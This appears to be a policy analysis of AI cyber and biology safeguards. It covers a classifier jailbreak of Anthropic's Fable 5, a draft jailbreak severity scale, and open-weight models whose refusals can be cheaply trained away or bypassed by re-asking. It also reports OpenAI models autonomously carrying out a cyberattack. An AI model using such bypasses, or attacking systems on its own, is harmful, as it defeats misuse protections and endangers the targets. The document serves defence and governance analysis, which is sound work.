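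Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back. The main outside check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That makes it less likely that Amazon had found a general weakness, but it doesn't show how dangerous this bypass was.

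The case is a good example of a jailbreak that doesn't make safeguards worthless. Amazon's researchers got past a classifier, but the model's most dangerous abilities apparently remained out of reach. The case doesn't show what would happen if someone obtained a universal jailbreak, because nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the time the model returned. It also provides little evidence about how quickly a criminal would have found the bypass or what they would have done with it, because the people who found it were researchers.

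### The repair and its cost

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so someone who modifies the technique may get past the classifier more often.

In exchange, Fable 5 began to flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, this was a poor trade for security, because the classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. An attacker loses little, while many programmers get a weaker assistant. The trade makes more sense if the government was right to worry that the technique could lead to something worse. Anthropic may also have had to accept it to get the controls lifted.

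### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the episode became so disruptive partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

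The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can learn the technique. Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if a jailbreak, even a narrow one, has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

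Suppose a tester finds a way to make a model write exploits that significantly speed up experts' work and would have severe consequences if misused. The method works on many kinds of flaw, but it takes a long series of carefully written prompts and many retries. The table follows this invented jailbreak through four situations, using numbers where Anthropic's description fixes the score and words where it calls for judgement.

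| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester reports it in confidence | 4 | High | Low | 0 |
| Someone publishes the method | 4 | High | Low | Full score |
| Someone publishes a program that automates it | 4 | High | High | Full score |
| Widely available tools can do the same work | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

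The total rises in each of the first three situations, even though the jailbreak unlocks the same abilities. In the fourth it drops to CJS-0, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. The scale thus separates three things that the argument against refusals tends to conflate: whether a universal jailbreak exists, how likely an attacker is to get it, and how much harm it would add.

On this scale, Amazon's bypass would score CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything it unlocked. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which its defence depended on capability gain, and it let that criterion override all the others. The choice is reasonable, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools adds no risk. But it gives a developer a strong incentive to find that other models can do the same, so someone other than the developer should probably do the scoring.

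Other companies' releases can also move the baseline. In September 2026 Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked the same abilities would have scored high on capability gain in June and much lower after GLM-5.3's release. The lower score would correctly reflect how little the jailbreak added, even though attackers would have become more dangerous.

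Anthropic used its own scale in September in the system card for Fable 5.1, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". The Frontier Model Forum's November scale has criteria that closely match three of Anthropic's. Ferreira compared the Forum's scale to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. The Forum's scale is a step towards a shared standard, but it was still only a proposal, and an industry scale would not bind a government that wanted to stop a model.

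### Narrower blocks and wider access

Anthropic spent the following months making the safeguards less intrusive. It started with Fable 5's near-total block on biology, which it had imposed because it was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons-related questions was enough. Well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and the model had become able to do real scientific work. In one test, the model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

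On 7 August Anthropic replaced this broad block with a narrower one. With advice from outside experts, it rewrote the rules it uses to train the classifier, describing harmless uses in much more detail. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results to a patient or help a doctor with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

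Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement has no figures for how many such requests it missed, or for how well it resisted jailbreaks compared with the old one. The 85% drop in fallbacks is good for users. The change may also have reduced security, depending on how much of the drop came from a smaller safety margin rather than a more accurate classifier.

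Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, made a similar change in cybersecurity by letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities, though writing exploits remained restricted. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's bypass had unlocked in June, so within three months Anthropic was openly offering much of the same help with a more capable model. The change is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the bypass had reached only low-risk work, although Anthropic made both judgements itself.

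Anthropic also widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, but it still expected fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. A wider margin can coexist with fewer false alarms if the classifier has become better at telling requests apart, or if fewer kinds of request are forbidden. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

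The developer was under commercial pressure to make these changes. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If overblocking drives customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards, a wide safety margin protects fewer people than the developer's own tests suggest.

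Business customers also disliked the 30-day storage of their data. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Anthropic announced a system with Fable 5.1 that will keep the data in cloud storage the customer controls. That improves privacy, but Anthropic wanted the stored data partly to find attacks that no single request reveals, so the new system will still need a way to find them.

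Anthropic increasingly relies on vetting for the people its classifiers hinder most. It planned from the start to lift safeguards one subject at a time, so a biologist in its first trusted access programme would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cyber blocks. By September the Life Sciences Verification Program gave approved researchers access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was preparing a similar route for cybersecurity. Any business on the Enterprise plan can also use Anthropic's Claude Security product to have Mythos 5.1 scan its code and suggest repairs for a person to review, without getting direct access to the model.

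Anthropic kept this division when it released the next versions on 9 November, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the two verification programmes, which the company had recently expanded.

Vetting helps where a classifier can't determine a user's intent, but an approved user, or anyone who steals that user's account, can misuse the abilities Anthropic has unlocked without a jailbreak. As more organisations join, the protection depends more on how well Anthropic checks applicants and whether it notices unusual activity on approved accounts.

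## Open-weight releases and the risk they add

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 in June because every copy ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, can't do the same because anyone can download and keep the model's weights. The argument against refusals is strongest for open-weight models like K3. But releasing such a model adds risk only if it lets attackers do something they couldn't already do with other tools.

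### Why safeguards fail on a downloaded model

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it until it stops refusing, with no need for a clever prompt. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed that this can leave the model's other abilities nearly intact. The altered copy is then as useful to the attacker as a universal jailbreak in the strict sense.

The training is also cheap. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) cites an estimate of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the price at a few thousand dollars. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could afford either sum but might not be able to do the training. Only one person has to do it, though, because that person can upload the altered copy for others. In the invented example,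 if an attacker takes one day to find such a copy, refusals remove about 3% of the risk.

Other safeguards, such as monitoring and patching, don't reach a downloaded copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, adds that the developer permanently loses the ability to choose who uses the model or to withdraw it. The institute's testers often didn't need to alter the models. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few cyber tasks, but the testers got past those refusals by asking again.

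Apart from filtered training data, the main remaining obstacle to misuse is the model's size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most attackers would have to rent servers, and the company renting them out could monitor how they are used. But attackers can choose which company to rent from, and GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, needs only about a ninth as much memory.

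### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to TechInformed, the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. These commercial terms would not stop a criminal from misusing the model.

The UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 before the weights came out and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack it completes, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

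The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model started with access to the network and had to carry out the attack by itself. A human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken to full code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
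| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76.2% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Before K3, Zhipu's June model, GLM-5.2, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. K3 improved on it but remained far behind the leading closed models, especially on the last and most dangerous stage of an exploit.

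The one complete attack is harder to interpret. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. At a rate of 10%, an attacker who tried seven similar networks would have a slightly better than even chance of completing the attack on at least one. But the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a path its designers had put there. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

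K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, so an attacker would not have needed a jailbreak for this kind of work. To measure the US models' capabilities, the evaluators had to switch off system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with an attack from K3 than from a much stronger closed model.

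K3 may also be more capable than these results suggest. The two institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they report no attempt to retrain it for attacks, something OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Irregular, a security company, ran its own copy of K3 and describes the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model did well on short, well-defined tasks, including certificate forgery and browser exploitation, and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

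None of this testing covered biology. The joint assessment and all three of Irregular's sets of tests covered only cyber capabilities, and the UK institute warns that its cybersecurity comparisons of open and closed models don't show how the models compare in other abilities. The results therefore can't show whether K3 is near the thresholds at which Anthropic and OpenAI require stronger protections against biological weapons. OpenAI measured the worst case for gpt-oss in biology before releasing it, but if someone did the same for K3 now and got an alarming result, Moonshot could no longer act on it.

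MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked another open model, a Chinese one with its guardrails removed, how to make a virus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct. Even a correct answer might not have helped a beginner much, given how little the 2025 models helped novices in the laboratory.

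### Measuring what a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. They noticed that many warnings about open models described what a model could do but not whether a search engine could do it too. Their framework has six steps, which might apply to K3 and cyberattacks as follows.

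1. Identify the threat. A criminal who already has a foothold in a small company's network lets K3 carry out the rest of the attack.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already break into such companies, and GLM-5.2 had been available to them for almost six weeks.
3. Examine existing defences. These include software updates, network monitoring and backups, which small companies often neglect.
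4. Look for evidence of added risk. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the attack once.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. A defender can use K3 to look for weaknesses, but a company with no security staff is unlikely to.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The network had no defenders, and the estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

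On this evidence, K3 modestly increased cybersecurity risk, mostly for badly defended targets. In biology, almost no evidence is available for the fourth step. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also found existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons.

The risk added by K3's release also depends on whether attackers can already get help from closed models. If safeguards on closed models were worthless, attackers could already get help from models far better than K3, and its release would have added almost nothing. If those safeguards hold, K3 gave many attackers the best help they could get. So someone who believes that refusals and other safeguards remove no risk can't consistently believe that an open model behind the frontier is dangerous because it lacks them, at least for attackers with access to both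 kinds of model.

### How small additions become large ones

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 about a month later. K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk summarises, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 scored zero, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%. In less than three months, open models went from building no working exploits in that test to nearly matching a model Anthropic had kept from the public.

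The last of these steps was large, but a series of small steps can add up to the same increase. If each new open model raises expected harm by 15%, expected harm quadruples after ten releases, yet each developer could truthfully say that its model added only 15% to the existing risk. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on a comparison of this kind.

This reasoning can be sound for a single developer. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss to itself, attackers would still have had the Chinese models. But the same reasoning is a poor guide for a government, whose rules can affect the whole series of releases. A government could instead compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, or set a limit on the total risk. Under the first rule, the tenth developer in the example would have to justify a fourfold increase. That may seem unfair to that developer, but the comparison would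 show how much the ten releases had added in total.

### The weakest link

If one capable model has no working safeguards, attackers can use it and ignore the rest. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI are wasting money on classifiers that also inconvenience honest users. Protection is unequal even among closed models, for which FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a universal jailbreak range from $58 to more than $14,000.

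Some evidence suggests that attackers do behave this way. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that models with weak safeguards can already be useful in serious attacks, but not what the same attacker would have done with a stronger model.

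An attacker wants the most capable model that will help them, so safeguards on a closed model matter to the extent that it outperforms the best unprotected one. The weakest-link argument omits this difference by treating all capable models as interchangeable. When K3 came out, the leading US models could develop about half of the ExploitBench flaws into full code execution, while K3 could not do this for any of them. The safeguards on those US models were therefore restricting access to an ability that attackers could not get by downloading K3.

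The argument is much stronger against safeguards on a closed model that is no more capable than open models. Strict cyber classifiers on such a model would achieve little, because anyone they blocked could download an equivalent. They might still stop people who act on impulse or don't know how to run an open model, but a persistent attacker would lose little more than the time it takes to switch.

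### The adaptation buffer

The UK AI Security Institute accepts much of the weakest-link argument. The cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so it becomes harder to ensure that every such model has safeguards. But the institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models still delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. During this delay, known as the adaptation buffer, defenders can repair software, and governments can write rules and prepare for attacks.

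How long the buffer lasts depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Evaluators estimate this gap by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) made this comparison for both general ability and cyber skill. CAISI (2026) had earlier assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Open-weight model | What evaluators compared | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate gap | Source |
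|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skill | Various | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | Not given | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | UK AISI |
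| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | Under 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |

The gap in cyber skill has therefore shrunk to roughly four to seven months. In July the UK institute cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had repeated much of that jump in exploit building. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, describes in his newsletter *Import AI 465* a shrinking distance between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier".

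When an ability reaches open models, it also tends to become cheaper to use. In the UK institute's tests, a long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus.

Four to seven months is enough for some kinds of defence, such as Project Glasswing's search for software flaws. But after a flaw is found, the software's maker has to fix it and users have to install the fix. A browser can update itself within days, while equipment in a factory or hospital may run old software for years. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to put basic protections in place and to use AI in their own defence.

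A buffer shortens the dangerous period even if it ends before defenders have finished adapting. If defenders need a year to adapt to a new ability and attackers get it after five months, the dangerous period lasts seven months instead of twelve. This assumes that defenders can use the closed model from the start, but a small company outside Project Glasswing had to rely on others to find and fix the flaws in its software.

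Zhipu tried a much shorter version of the same idea. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, and that the company then released the weights under the MIT licence, which puts almost no conditions on their use. Two weeks could be enough time to fix a few urgent flaws, but a large organisation could hardly install the fixes that quickly.

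The buffer is harder to assess in biology because none of the estimates in the table measures how far open models trail closed ones in helping with a biological weapon. Vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take years to put in place, so a delay of a few months helps defenders less. But attackers would need months of laboratory work after they got the model, and governments could use that time too.

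The safeguards on closed models also affect how long the buffer lasts. Chinese developers have trained their models partly by distillation from American ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources who say Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because measures against distillation had become more effective. Zhipu released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November.

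If these reports are right, the gap may widen again in 2027. Measures against distillation differ from refusals because they target large-scale copying rather than dangerous requests, but they show that an imperfect safeguard on a closed model can delay the arrival of an equally capable open one.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

UK AISI lists several benefits of open weights that a closed model can't easily match. A hospital or bank can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and know that nobody will change or withdraw it. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings, which is necessary for some safety research, including some of the institute's own. Most of the experiments on removing dangerous knowledge required access to weights.

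Open-weight releases also help defenders. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to contain a cyberattack that OpenAI's models had carried out autonomously. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

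Kapoor and colleagues also value openness because it spreads the power to decide what AI may do. With closed models, a few companies and the governments that regulate them hold that power. Fable 5's customers lost access for 19 days after a government order, but no order could have cut off someone running K3 on their own machines. Vonk, who often recommends running models locally, likes that nobody can take them away, but he acknowledges that this also makes GLM-5.3 dangerous.

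The case for restriction starts from that permanence. A developer that misjudges a closed model can correct the mistake, as Anthropic did in June, but an open model remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A developer should therefore want more evidence before publishing weights than before opening a service to the public. K3 was instead released on less evidence, with no biology results in the joint assessment and only preliminary ones in cybersecurity.

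MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants governments to review them as they would closed models and to ban those that fail. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only honest users, since copies spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them through large cloud companies, and that US law can reach both. A ban would therefore leave dangerous models available only in places that ordinary users avoid.

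The reply is more convincing for K3, which few people can run without a data centre, than for smaller models. It is also more convincing for casual criminals than for states or organised groups, who can use servers elsewhere. MacCarthy admits that US law can't easily reach these and proposes cooperation with China on a few narrow dangers, including biological weapons. Without such cooperation, an American ban would do little about models that Chinese companies publish.

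Restricting only American open models could make things worse. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and small companies will build on open models because they can't afford to train their own, and that they would turn to Chinese models if American ones disappeared. This is a good reason for the US to want competitive open models, but a weaker reason to publish a particular model before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities.

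In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel look for a position between the two sides. They recommend better technical safeguards, common standards and preparation for the misuse that will happen anyway. Preparation is currently the most dependable of the three because it works whichever model an attacker uses. The technical safeguards depend mainly on methods such as data filtering, which users can still reverse with modest resources.

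### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, according to Irregular. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per active parameter for each token of text, so a model like that would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, which is not unusual for a large model.

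Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under its safety chapter, they should make their safeguards robust against both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. It would be hard to meet that standard with refusal training on an open-weight model if someone can undo the training for $1,200. The code doesn't forbid open release, but a developer publishing a model with systemic risk would in practice need to argue that the model is safe enough even after an attacker has altered it. For open weights, the code therefore supports nearly the same conclusion as the argument against refusals.

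The code also uses marginal risk in one place, where it drops its requirements for protecting a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is sensible for each model considered alone, but it means that every open release exempts all less capable models from those requirements.

Enforcement is the Act's weak point. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't reach copies on private machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

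US policy is looser for open models than for closed ones. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence. In August the White House presented a framework for these reviews to the leading companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would leave out open models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the government might still review American open models later if their abilities increase sharply.

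The framework's details are uncertain because the government has not published it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. CAISI tests Chinese open models, but it finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release, and its tests don't give it the power to stop a release.

The US government has mostly responded to Chinese models with indirect measures. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no general ban as of October 2026 and describes a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. The November rule on computing power may slow the next Chinese models, but it doesn't affect K3 or GLM-5.3, which people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks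 of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints but can't restore a developer's control over published weights.

The US government has been strictest with the models that had the strongest safeguards. In June it restricted Fable 5 over one jailbreak that Anthropic could repair, and in August it planned to exempt open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. This is partly because the government can give orders to an American company that runs its own servers but has much less control over weights from Beijing. But the exemption also covers American open models, whose developers could submit to a review before publishing them.
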